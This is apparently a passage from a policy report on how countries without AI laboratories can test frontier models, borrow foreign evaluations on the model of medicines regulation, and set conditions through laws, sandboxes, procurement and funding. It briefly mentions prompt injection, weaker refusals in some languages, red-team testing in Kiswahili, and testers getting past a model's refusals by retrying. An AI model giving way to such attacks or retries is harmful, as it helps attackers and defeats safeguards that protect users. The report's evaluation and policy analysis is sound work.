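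A few of the 13 lighter assessments come closer to examining these harms. One looked at an AI service that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had worked hard to check the answers against reliable sources, but they had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in the material it reads. Several organisations supplied the data, the model and the service, and the assessors asked who would be responsible if a farmer got bad advice. More such services are coming. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility programmes, mainly in poorer countries.

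### Which risks to test first

There is still a good case for starting with weapons and hacking. A disease engineered with a model's help can cross any border, and a country with few hospital beds would suffer badly. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, calls the risks of frontier models universal but unequally distributed. Orembo also accepts these dangers as legitimate concerns.

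The evidence on hacking is more concrete than the evidence on biological weapons. The United Nations panel reports that in spring 2026 an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A frontier model also turned publicly known flaws in Linux into reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. Most of the world's servers run Linux, so a hospital in Lusaka could be open to the same attack as one in London. On biological weapons, the panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but says the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. That uncertainty is a reason to keep testing, since a mistake could be irreversible.

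Local harms can go unnoticed. In the child-welfare audit, the families had no way to see the scores, and the error rate was discovered only because a funder paid someone to look. This weakens a further argument for this order, that people notice local harms and can correct them but cannot undo a pandemic.

Even if Britain and Ethiopia agree that pathogens are the greater danger, Britain can reasonably start by testing for help with pathogens and Ethiopia by testing translation. American and British agencies and the largest developers already test whether models help with weapons and hacking. Ethiopia would learn little by repeating those tests, and it probably couldn't get the virologists and early access it would need. But few foreign testers are likely to check the Tigrinya translations used in a clinic.

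Local and global testing overlap where a safeguard depends on language. The joint exercises found weaker refusals in some languages, so a Hausa speaker who checks whether a model will help with a weapon when asked in Hausa is doing both kinds of testing.

### Whether the priorities compete

The two kinds of tests mostly need different people.

| What is tested | Who is needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
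| Help with biological weapons | Virologists, machine learning engineers | Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Medical translation | Native speakers, a bilingual physician | The study of Tigrinya and Amharic |
| Social stereotypes | Experts on the society, translators, annotators | *BharatBBQ* |
| Errors in a hospital system | Statisticians, clinicians, people with access to records | Robot Laura |

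A British virologist who tests AI models for pathogen risks could do little to check how they perform in Tigrinya, but engineers and statisticians can do both kinds of work, and they are scarce. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. If a country has three qualified engineers, sending two to an international hacking exercise could stop the rest of its testing, which is one reason Orembo wants African countries to share an institute.

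The money also comes largely from different sources. National governments pay for safety institutes, partly out of concern for their own security, while a development bank, a development agency or a UN programme paid for each of the Eticas audits and assessments in these regions. If Britain cut its tests for weapons risks, the savings would probably not go to a clinic in Eritrea. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, and they want funders to make evaluation a condition of those grants. They also put the average budget of a safety institute at $10 million, which looks too low because the British, EU and Canadian allocations that Dias lists would alone bring the average across the ten-member International Network to about $15 million.

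Local testing and work on frontier risks compete more directly within a national AI budget. Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion on AI through 2028, with less than 0.5% of it for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million over several years for every kind of check, from hacking tests to hospital audits. Moving just 1% of the plan's total into oversight would roughly triple that amount, and would do more for local testing than shifting the entire existing oversight budget away from frontier risks.

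## When a foreign test result can be borrowed

A country with a small budget for AI oversight can spend more of it on local testing if it can safely accept foreign results for everything else. Few countries can fully assess every drug their citizens take, so medicines regulators have borrowed each other's work for decades. They do this when the foreign authority is competent, the product is the same, the full assessment is available, and someone has checked the differences that matter locally. Test results for frontier models are harder to borrow, mainly because the models change quickly and government testers publish little.

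### How medicines regulators borrow

The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) describes two ways a regulator can use another authority's work. Under reliance, the regulator gives significant weight to the other authority's assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Under recognition, it accepts the foreign decision without further assessment, which usually requires a binding legal basis. Suppose Switzerland has approved a new malaria drug. If Zambia relies on Swiss work, its regulator reads the Swiss report, checks a few points itself and decides whether to license the drug. If Zambia recognises Swiss decisions, the Swiss approval is enough.

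Both can be one-way. Mexico recognises approvals from certain foreign regulators without requiring them to recognise its own in return. Mutual recognition takes much longer to set up, because each side has to show that its system is equivalent to the other's.

WHO advises every regulator to publish a list of the foreign authorities it trusts and its reasons for choosing them. To help, WHO grades national regulators on a four-level scale and designates the strongest as WHO-Listed Authorities. By the end of 2025, there were 41 WHO-Listed Authorities from 39 countries. The user of such a list remains responsible for the choice, as WHO (2026) states in its July list of trusted authorities for medical devices.

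WHO also assesses some products itself. This service, called prequalification, began in 1987 to guide UNICEF's vaccine purchases and covered about 1,143 products by December 2024, according to Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo (2026), in *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa*. Prequalification does not license a product anywhere. A manufacturer still has to apply in each country, but it can ask for a faster route called collaborative registration:

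1. The manufacturer agrees that WHO may share its unredacted reports with the national regulator.
2. The regulator confirms that the product is the one WHO assessed.
3. It checks whether WHO's conclusions hold under local conditions.
4. It makes its own decision within 90 days.
5. WHO tells it about later changes to the product.

After approval, the regulator still has to watch for side effects, check what is on sale and oversee local manufacturers, which no foreign authority can do for it. WHO therefore warns governments not to treat reliance as a reason to weaken their own regulator. It also recommends relying, where possible, on the original assessment rather than on a decision that was itself based on someone else's.

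### What reliance achieved in Africa

Joint reviews have saved time. ZaZiBoNa, a scheme founded by Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, assessed 333 applications in its first decade. The median time to a recommendation was 12 months, compared with 650 days under some national procedures. In East Africa, the median joint assessment took 372 days between 2012 and 2020, but 240 days in 2019. Collaborative registration can be faster still. WHO reported that 38 diagnostic products had gone through it in an average of 71 days. Manufacturers choose which products to submit, so some of the gain may come from products that were easier to assess.

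The process often stalled after the joint work was done. East African regulators are supposed to issue national licences within 90 days of a joint recommendation. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* (Miletic, Adam and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 12 drug companies. Of those that answered, apparently only six, 83% said Tanzania met the deadline, but all said Kenya missed it. National licensing took more than 900 days in some cases, and many companies came to prefer applying to each country separately. The researchers work for drug companies or their trade federation.

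*Evaluation of the Good Review Practices of Countries* reports that ZaZiBoNa members sent manufacturers questions about the same product at different times, which cancelled out some of the benefit of a joint review. ZaZiBoNa has no legal authority to make its members act together. The opinions of the African Medicines Agency, which began full operations in October 2025, do not bind national regulators either (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, *The African Medicines Agency*, 2026).

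Depending on one central assessor causes delays. WHO did not prequalify the first mpox vaccine until September 2024, nearly two years after Europe and North America started using it. Britain's AISI could become a similar bottleneck. AISI paused high-risk cyber testing in 2026, and a country that relied only on AISI would have had no new results of that kind to borrow during the pause.

When a country is slow to accept foreign test results for a drug, patients wait longer for treatment, because a drug normally stays off the market until a regulator approves it. The same delay for a chatbot leaves users unprotected, because a chatbot is usually on sale before any ministry has looked at it. Drug companies also have a strong reason to hand over their data, because they cannot sell without a licence. AI developers need no licence in most importing countries, so a ministry has much less to offer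 them in return for a confidential test report.

### Whose tests to trust

No organisation grades AI testers as WHO grades medicines regulators, so each importing country has to judge them for itself. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs*, published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) in February 2026, has some useful advice on this. In one of its examples, a regulator wants to rely on a foreign authority that doesn't assess low-risk devices before sale, so it accepts the authority's judgement only on moderate- and high-risk devices.

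A government can decide subject by subject how much to trust an AI tester. AISI has a long record of testing for hacking, so its findings there deserve a lot of weight, but that record is little evidence of how well it can judge medical advice in Telugu. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that governments often specialise in risks that match their own priorities, so a country that borrows results will probably need several sources and find some subjects that none of them covers.

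A ministry can also judge a single report without rating the whole institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. It covers whether testers had enough access, computing power and time, and whether they were free to choose their methods and present their results. An official with no technical training could email the testers most of these questions.

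WHO's preference for original assessments matters here too, because a system card gives only the developer's account of a government's findings.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If AISI gets a model to break into a simulated network, the model can do it, but if AISI fails, a tester with more time or better tools might still succeed. An importing country can therefore act on a foreign warning with much less checking than it would need before relying on a foreign finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

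### Whether it is the same model

For medicines, "the same product" means the same ingredients, strength, intended use and manufacturing process, among other things. For diagnostic tests, *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* adds design, product codes, labelling and instructions for use. The equivalents for an AI product are the model version, the system prompt, the filters, the tools the model can use and any retraining by the supplier.

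Small differences in how a model is deployed can change its test results substantially. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, handled conversations about self-harm much better on Anthropic's chat service than through the API with no system prompt. A ministry that borrowed the chat service's score for a product built on the API would be relying on a test of a different product.

Some mismatches between the tested model and the local product do no harm, depending on the finding. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without Anthropic's standard cyber safeguards. If a model cannot complete an attack without filters, it almost certainly cannot complete it with them, so a country whose suppliers use the filtered version could still borrow that result. But if a model fails to complete an attack when testers give it no tools, a product that can browse the web and run code might still complete it. A foreign test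 for dangerous abilities should therefore give the model at least as much freedom as the local product does, and a foreign test of safeguards should use protections no stronger than the local product's.

An open-weight model is easy to check against the version that was tested. The supplier can calculate a checksum, a short code derived from the model's files, and compare it with the checksum of the tested files. With a closed model, the ministry has to rely on the developer's assurance that the model is the same, and the developer can change a filter without changing the model's name. For medicines, WHO expects the manufacturer to confirm in its application that the product is the same and to point out anything it has learned since the foreign review.

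Medicines regulators use reliance for changes as well as first approvals. Singapore, for instance, has a shorter route for a change to a medicine if one of its five reference agencies has already approved an identical change. Reliance is harder to use for updates to AI models, which change much faster than medicines. Even a ministry that matched the 71-day average for diagnostics could not have finished reviewing Fable 5.1 before its successor went on sale.

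A ministry could set different expiry rules for different findings. If one version of a model can write working attack code, its successor probably can too, so the warning should stand until new evidence contradicts it. A finding that the safeguards held applies only to the version tested, so it should lapse when the supplier switches to another version.

IMDRF advises regulators to decide in advance whether a product stays eligible if the reference country takes it off the market, and whether that depends on the reason. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, importing countries could not tell from the withdrawal alone whether the models were dangerous to their own citizens or whether the US government wanted to keep a powerful technology from foreigners. Danger to their citizens would be a reason to stop using a model, while a US wish to restrict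 access would only be a reason to have a backup supplier.

### Whether the report is available

A regulator can rely on an assessment only if it can read it. According to Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, a 2021 study by the Pan American Health Organization found that the American and Canadian regulators did not publish key facts such as a medicine's composition and the addresses of its manufacturing sites. Other regulators need those facts to confirm that they have the same product, and they often have to repeat the review when the facts are missing.

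The agency that shares the most information has the most influence. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* reports that regulators rely mainly on the European Medicines Agency, partly because unredacted American reports are hard to get. In a company survey described in *Reliance into Action*, 54% named the unredacted report as a hurdle, and 44% named overly strict definitions of what counts as the same product. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* found that when several regulators received the complete European report on a new use for a cancer drug, they approved it three months sooner on average, a 38% reduction in approval time. This was a single pilot with one drug, but the result is consistent with the complaints from elsewhere.

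AI testing is more secretive than medicines regulation. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* described public reporting on government-led assessments as uncommon and limited. Even Thurnherr (2025), who favours sharing, argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the International Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Most importing countries do not belong to the network, so they could miss even the findings that Thurnherr would share.

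When a medicines regulator cannot get a report from the foreign authority, it asks the manufacturer for a copy. A ministry could do the same with AI developers, because they receive confidential findings about their own models. Until it has seen such a report, the ministry should treat a developer's statement that a government tested the model only as evidence that a test took place.

### Which findings travel

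A competent, complete report on the right product can still be wrong for a particular country. Medicines regulators check whether local patients commonly have other illnesses, what other drugs they take and whether the product will survive the climate. *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* (Sachdeva, 2024) explains that international guidelines define storage tests well for two of the four climatic zones, but that regulators never agreed on common long-term conditions for the hot dry and hot humid zones. Europe, Japan and the United States had founded the body that wrote the guidelines. Language raises a similar problem for AI, because safeguards are tested most thoroughly in English.

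In a hypothetical country where most people speak Kiswahili, the welfare ministry wants an assistant that can answer questions about benefits and file claims. A local company has built one on a closed American model. The ministry has the model's system card and a public British report on the same version.

| Type | Foreign finding | Can the ministry use it? | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
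| Capability | The model can break into simulated networks | Yes, since it has this ability wherever people use it | Warn the national cybersecurity agency |
| Capability | Testers got no useful help with a pathogen | Only for the version and tools tested | Look for new results after each update |
| Safeguard | The model refuses to help with fraud in English | As a starting point | Have Kiswahili speakers try similar requests on the finished assistant |
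| Safeguard | The developer's filters block requests about weapons | Yes, if the assistant uses the same filters | Confirm that they are on, then try Kiswahili and mixed Kiswahili and English |
| Use | The model does well on general knowledge exams | No | Have benefits officers compare its answers with national rules |
| Use | The model completes office tasks with simulated tools | Only as a sign that the product is worth trying | Run invented claims through the ministry's own forms |
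| Use | None on who is wrongly refused benefits | There is nothing to borrow | Record complaints and compare refusals between groups |

The safeguard checks take fairly little work because the foreign testers have already worked out what to ask about. Suppose Kiswahili speakers make 100 harmful requests and the assistant handles all of them safely. If it failed 3% of the time, it would have only about a 5% chance (0.97<sup>100</sup>) of handling all 100 safely. The ministry can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate on requests like these is below 3%. To be as confident that it is below 1%, the ministry would need about 300 requests without a failure.

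That calculation covers only the kinds of request the speakers tried. Testers usually keep their most effective attacks secret, and a trick that works in English may stop working in translation. The speakers should therefore write some of the requests themselves, including requests for help with scams that are common locally.

Foreign laboratories are unlikely to produce the findings on use, which take the most effort. A British tester doesn't know the country's benefit rules and has no access to its claims. The deployment risk here also depends largely on what happens after the assistant makes a mistake, which the ministry controls.

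### Proposals to recognise AI tests across borders

Several proposals would bring parts of this system to AI. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) proposes that the EU's AI Office and Britain's AISI should agree on how to set and measure risk thresholds, leading to "mutual risk measurement recognition". Each would accept the other's measurements but would not have to accept its decisions.

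*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that safety institutes specialise and share their results, partly because developers will not want to undergo many tests that give the same evidence. If the institutes agreed on the steps for testing a particular risk and wrote them into their national rules, they would create a common standard similar to the one international inspectors use for nuclear material.

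Scale AI has proposed something closer to prequalification. In *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, it announced that developers would be able to test a model once, using methods developed with the US institute, and share the results with institutes around the world "if desired". Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it would benefit from this arrangement. Because sharing would be optional, a developer could keep a bad result to itself.

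As of December 2026, no government appears to have a working scheme for accepting another government's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates countries on mutual recognition of certification, but the rating is based on whether the national accreditation body has joined one of two general agreements, neither specific to AI. The EU's AI Act allows testing bodies in partner countries to assess high-risk AI systems, but they would apply European rules, and the provision doesn't cover tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities.

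A health ministry that already relies on a foreign regulator's approvals of medical devices could do the same for some products built on frontier models. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) defines medical devices to include software intended for diagnosis or treatment, so the ministry could rely on the regulator's approval of a diagnostic assistant, for example. It would still have to check that the approval applies to the version and language used in its own country. This route does not cover general chatbots, even though people ask them about their health.

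The biggest obstacle to full recognition is that AI testers still rarely make a decision that anyone else could recognise. AISI reports what it found and leaves the release decision to the developer, whereas a medicines regulator approves or rejects a drug. Importing countries can therefore rely on a foreign tester's findings, but usually have no approval to recognise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026) found that the jurisdictions it studied had converged on requiring tests but mostly had not addressed what passing one would mean. Singapore may eventually accredit testers under its framework, which would help others judge their competence but would not create a common pass mark.

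Politics is another obstacle. CEPA describes competing efforts to set the standard, including a European law meant to become the "global benchmark", a Japanese-led G7 project and calls from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for an American-led body. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* described the International Network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal after the United States withdrew from joint testing. The network says it has refocused on the science of evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Better science could still make national results easier to compare. Medicines regulators, for example, needed comparable methods before they could trust each other's work.

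Adan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that wider access to evaluation can entrench dependence on whoever controls the models, computers and methods. Kenya wrote tasks on fraud for the joint exercise on AI agents, but there is no record that its institute ran the models itself. If Kenya borrowed the results, it would rely on a test that it helped write but might not be able to repeat.

For medicines, WHO says a regulator can rely on a foreign assessment without becoming dependent on it, because it keeps the final decision and enough expertise to question the assessment. This is convincing where the regulator can refuse a licence, but a ministry with no legal power over AI products may be unable to act on a foreign test report.

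## What a government without a laboratory can require

In most importing countries, a frontier model reaches users without passing any official check. People use a chat service that runs on the developer's servers abroad, a local company uses the model's API to build a product, or someone downloads and runs an open-weight model. A government can try to block a foreign website, but it has far more power over the hospitals, banks and software companies in its own territory. Most of what it can usefully require therefore applies to them.

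### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models are the hardest to control because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that these models trail closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, which gives governments some warning of what open-weight models will be able to do.

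The institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a longer exercise, models had to attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the long one.

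Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI earlier estimated a lag of four to eight months for AI performance in general, based on outside data.

A national cybersecurity agency needs access to the best closed models, or a warning from someone who has that access, to know what to fix first in those months. The delay is too short for legislation. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and companies have until at least March 2027 to meet its strictest requirements. Those 15 months are more than twice the longest lag in the institute's current estimate.

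The estimate covers only hacking, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The AI Security Institute does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag held, open models would have caught up with those two between August and November, so a cautious agency would already plan for attackers who have a model that capable.

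Safeguards are unlikely to stop those attackers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again. At advertised prices, a full run of the long exercise cost about $1.19 with that model, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Where a government can set conditions

A government has several ways to demand evidence about an AI product, and they differ most in what happens if the company refuses.

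| Lever | Who acts | When | Evidence | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI law (Vietnam) | Science ministry | Before a high-risk system goes into use | Self-assessment or outside certificate | Officials can suspend the system |
| Professional rules (Brazil) | Medical council | When doctors or hospitals use AI | Internal checks on safety and quality | Doctors and hospitals cannot use the product within the rules |
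| Public purchasing | The ministry that is buying | Before signing or renewing a contract | Whatever the tender specifies | The company loses the sale |
| Sandbox (Kenya) | Communications regulator | When a company applies | Results of a supervised trial | The company forgoes the trial and its benefits |
| Agreement with a developer | Government and developer | Whenever they agree | Early access or test results | Usually nothing |
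| Loan or grant | Development bank or foundation | Before it pays | Independent evaluation | The project loses its funding |

### AI laws in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Brazil

Vietnam's AI law took effect on March 1, 2026. It requires providers to classify their AI systems as high, medium or low risk before putting them into use, according to the translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by VGP, the government's news service. The provider is whoever offers the system under its own name, even if someone else built it, so a Hanoi company that sells a tutoring app running on an OpenAI model would be the app's provider.

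The law does not require OpenAI to submit the model itself for testing before release. Nam Dương's *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* quotes the government's Decree 142, under which classification covers AI systems but excludes models unless they are part of a particular system. ChatGPT is a system, so the law can apply to it, but mainly through lighter duties such as labelling.

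Only systems on an official list have to meet the strictest requirements. Vietnam's prime minister issued the list on June 30. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, counts 46 entries, including 31 for transport and two for healthcare. Both healthcare entries are for surgery, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A clinic chatbot like the one in the Malawi example would not be on the list, even if it advised patients on doses. The Hanoi tutoring app might be, because one entry covers systems that generate educational content from uncontrolled data sources.

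The list also includes banking systems that make credit decisions on their own. But many entries apply only when nobody meaningfully reviews the AI's output. A company could try to avoid the rules by paying a clerk to click "approve", so an inspector would have to judge whether the clerk was really reviewing the output.

The provider of each listed system must show that the system meets the law's requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. An outside body must certify some systems, and providers can assess the rest themselves. Providers have to disclose only information they can lawfully access and control, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The Hanoi company could submit its own test results and OpenAI's public system card, but not OpenAI's unpublished results.

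Vietnam's decree accepts technical documentation that follows equivalent international standards, which saves a foreign company some paperwork. The law also encourages countries to recognise each other's conformity assessments, but it has no provision for accepting a British or American test of a model in place of Vietnam's own assessment.

Vietnamese officials can suspend a system if its provider misstates the risk. After a serious incident, they can also order a recall or a new assessment. These powers are easiest to use against a company with staff in Vietnam. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact in the country, and those whose systems require outside certification need an office or authorised representative there. In June, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins still found it unclear how this last requirement applied to services supplied from abroad.

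The liability rules may encourage testing more than the inspections do. If a high-risk system causes harm, the organisation using it must normally compensate the victim, even if everyone followed the rules. The organisation can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. A bank facing that liability has good reason to demand test results before it buys a system. As of December 2026, there is no record of how well the inspections or liability rules work for listed systems, because companies have until March 1, 2027 to comply, or until September 1, 2027 for systems already operating in healthcare, education and finance.

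Kazakhstan's law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), is shorter and, according to EY (2025), came into force on January 18, 2026. It also lets owners classify their own systems. It defines an AI model as software for "specialized tasks" and has no category for general-purpose models, so it doesn't require a frontier model to be tested before release. It has no rule on foreign test reports either.

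Government agencies in Kazakhstan can publish lists of trusted high-risk systems, and an owner who wants a system listed must have it audited. Listing is optional, according to AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*. Khamidullina, a lawyer who has written a guide to the law, says audits are mandatory for high-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure. Auditors must examine the quality and legality of the training data and look for banned functions, such as manipulating people or scoring their social behaviour. They could not examine a closed foreign model's training data unless the developer cooperated.

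Users in Kazakhstan can ask what data an AI system used to reach a decision, but only as far as the user agreement allows. The company that writes the agreement therefore largely decides how useful this right is.

Rules on where a system runs may affect the choice of model more than the audits do. Kazakhstan requires local systems with no connection to public networks for legally restricted data. Vietnam's prime minister can list important applications that must run on national infrastructure. A closed model served from California could not meet the Kazakh requirement, so officials who handle restricted data will probably turn to open-weight models. Local testers can examine these models freely, but the models' safeguards are easier to remove.

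Brazil had no general AI law in force as of August 2026. The Senate passed a bill in December 2024. Leaders in the Chamber of Deputies planned a vote for May 27, 2026, but postponed it repeatedly because of political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). During the Senate debate, legislators dropped the idea of a single AI authority. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, says they chose a system built on existing regulators, such as those for medicines, aviation and banking. Some Brazilian regulators have already made their own rules.

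### Professional rules and supervised trials

Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine adopted rules on AI in February 2026, and they took effect on August 26. AI may support a doctor, but the doctor must make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. An AI system may not give patients a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly. Hospitals that develop or buy AI must set up internal processes to ensure its safety and quality.

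A government can enforce these rules without a laboratory. An inspector can open a hospital's chatbot, describe some symptoms and see whether it offers a diagnosis. In practice the rules can do little about a patient who asks ChatGPT at home. They would also be a poor fit for a country with very few doctors. In Malawi, a similar ban could stop a clinic chatbot from telling a mother that her child probably has malaria, even if no doctor was available that day.

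A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The Communications Authority of Kenya runs one for digital products in general, described in its *CA Regulatory Sandbox*. Under its *Eligibility Requirements*, an applicant must have a company in Kenya or a licence from an equivalent foreign regulator, and must intend to offer the product in Kenya afterwards. Accepting a foreign licence for eligibility doesn't mean Kenya accepts foreign test results.

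The Kenyan regulator charges no application fee for its sandbox and can waive some equipment approvals, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Kenya's ICT Sandbox*. Those benefits could attract a start-up with a new device, but they offer little to OpenAI, whose chatbot reaches Kenyans without the regulator's help. In April, Kamau (2026) reported in *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox* that participants at a meeting in Nairobi had recommended a separate 90-day sandbox for AI. It would also struggle to attract companies like OpenAI unless they gained something by joining.

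Brazil's data protection authority has gone further with AI. It chose three companies for a sandbox that began its first cycle in March 2026 and was due to run until December. One of them, Prevvine, makes a medical assistant from customised language models and is using a testing tool called HarpIA to have medical professionals assess it. The authority works with an AI centre at the University of São Paulo, so it doesn't need its own laboratory. Three companies are very few for a country of Brazil's size, but the sandbox tests finished products with the people who will use them.

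Companies can benefit from joining Vietnam's sandbox because officials can use the results to recognise a conformity assessment or reduce a company's other duties. But VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) stresses that a successful trial is not a licence to sell the product. The same caution applies in other countries, because a company may be tempted to advertise a place in a sandbox as government approval.

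### Public purchasing and agreements with developers

A ministry that buys an AI product can set conditions without waiting for a new law, if its purchasing rules allow them. It can require the supplier to name the model version, submit test conversations in local languages and give notice before changing the model. It can also insist on repeating the tests after each change. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 in less than ten weeks, so a contract that says only "Claude" could cover several products within a year.

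The conditions a government sets when it buys AI products protect only the people who use those products. But the state is often the largest customer in health and education, and a company that has tested its product in Chichewa for a ministry can offer the same version to private clinics.

Governments often use purchasing to promote AI rather than to check it. Vietnam's law gives AI products priority in public bidding, and Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* reports that the decree aims to stimulate demand. But Vietnam also requires state agencies to write an impact assessment when they operate a high-risk system or one that significantly affects human rights. They must publish everything in it except secrets and personal data. A clinic chatbot that is not on the high-risk list might still need an assessment if a public hospital ran it.

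In Brazil, a senator's bill on AI in schools would link public purchasing to testing more directly. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on National Ethical Parameters for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a testing requirement under public procurement. The bill reached the Senate in May 2026, so it is evidence only that legislators are considering this approach.

An agreement with the developer can cover what a supplier cannot provide, such as access to a model before release. Britain's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others are the best-known examples. Britain can offer expert testers in return, but a country without them would have to offer something else. India has a very large market, and a smaller country could supply native speakers, clinicians and locally written test questions. Kenya did something similar when it wrote fraud tasks for the joint exercise on AI agents.

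A country without a laboratory should probably start by asking the developer to promise to report serious failures found elsewhere, name a contact for emergencies and provide test results for the country's own languages. These would help it more than early access, which it could make little use of. An agreement should also state what happens if the developer breaks it. Britain's access depends on goodwill, which did not prevent an interruption in September 2026 when the US government objected.

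### Whether lenders and donors could fill the gap

In many poorer countries, a development bank or foundation pays for the AI systems that affect people most. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that these funders should require independent evaluation. They think audits are rare because nobody demands and pays for them, and that skilled auditors will appear once someone does. They know of no major funder that makes this a binding condition of funding. The World Bank's framework for limiting social and environmental harm from its projects doesn't mention AI.

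Two newer funds, Current AI (launched in 2025 with $400 million) and Humanity AI (a coalition of foundations that pledged $500 million), aim to steer AI towards the public interest. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, neither makes evaluation a condition of funding. The Inter-American Development Bank has come closer to requiring it. In 2020 it had their organisation, Eticas, screen AI projects that were seeking money to expand during the pandemic, and it later adopted the screening as a permanent internal tool.

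Conditions on funding or publication have changed researchers' behaviour before. In 2005, medical journal editors began to refuse papers on clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards, which suggests that researchers had been choosing which outcomes to report. This is good evidence that funders can force disclosure, but weaker evidence that they can create auditors, because medical researchers can register a trial without learning a new profession.

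Dias presents evidence that a lack of skills is a real obstacle. Certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI, and few people fully understand the new international standard for managing it. But some of the evidence supports Eticas, because it shows that companies found testers once they had a reason to look. One person Dias interviewed said that the companies in developing countries that test their AI are mainly those with international clients, and that they do so because of rules such as the EU's AI Act.

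Money would solve some shortages much faster than others. A funder can rent computing power within days. It can also hire an experienced foreign auditor, as the funders of the Eticas projects did. Eticas describes its work in these countries as cheap, but that is partly because it had already done several hundred audits and assessments. A new team in Lilongwe would be slower and would need people to learn from, so a grant that pays only for a visiting auditor could leave Malawi as dependent as before. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this and want funders to build capacity in the regions where the systems operate.

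Money also doesn't guarantee access. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link records about people, but couldn't get access and published its method and human rights findings instead. The 13 lighter assessments by Eticas went better because developers shared their code, data and models, with encouragement from the German development agency behind the projects. A grant agreement signed before an assessment can require this cooperation, as well as publication of the results even if they are embarrassing.

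If funders set aside 5% of the $350 million to $600 million they spend each year on AI for development, evaluation would get $17.5 million to $30 million a year, two to three times the initial trust-and-safety allocations of India and Brazil combined. That would pay for many audits of finished products, but it would not give anyone access to a closed frontier model before release. Eticas is therefore largely right that money and demand are the main obstacles to evaluating local products, but the claim is much less convincing for pre-deployment evaluation of frontier models.

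The Anthropic and Gates Foundation partnership includes grants as well as credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that many health and farming services could come to rely on one company's model, be judged by that company's benchmarks, and face higher costs when the credits run out. They recommend independent evaluation and open tests that work with any model. A ministry could ask for both before it joins such a programme, when its bargaining position is strongest.

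### What a small market can safely ask for

A developer that dislikes a country's conditions can delay releasing its product there or not release it at all. Suppose a law requires local tests that cost the developer $200,000 a year. In a country with 50,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month, annual revenue is $12 million and the tests are a minor expense. With 500 subscribers, revenue is $120,000, and the developer would lose money by complying. These numbers are invented, but any requirement that costs as much in Malawi as in India creates the same problem.

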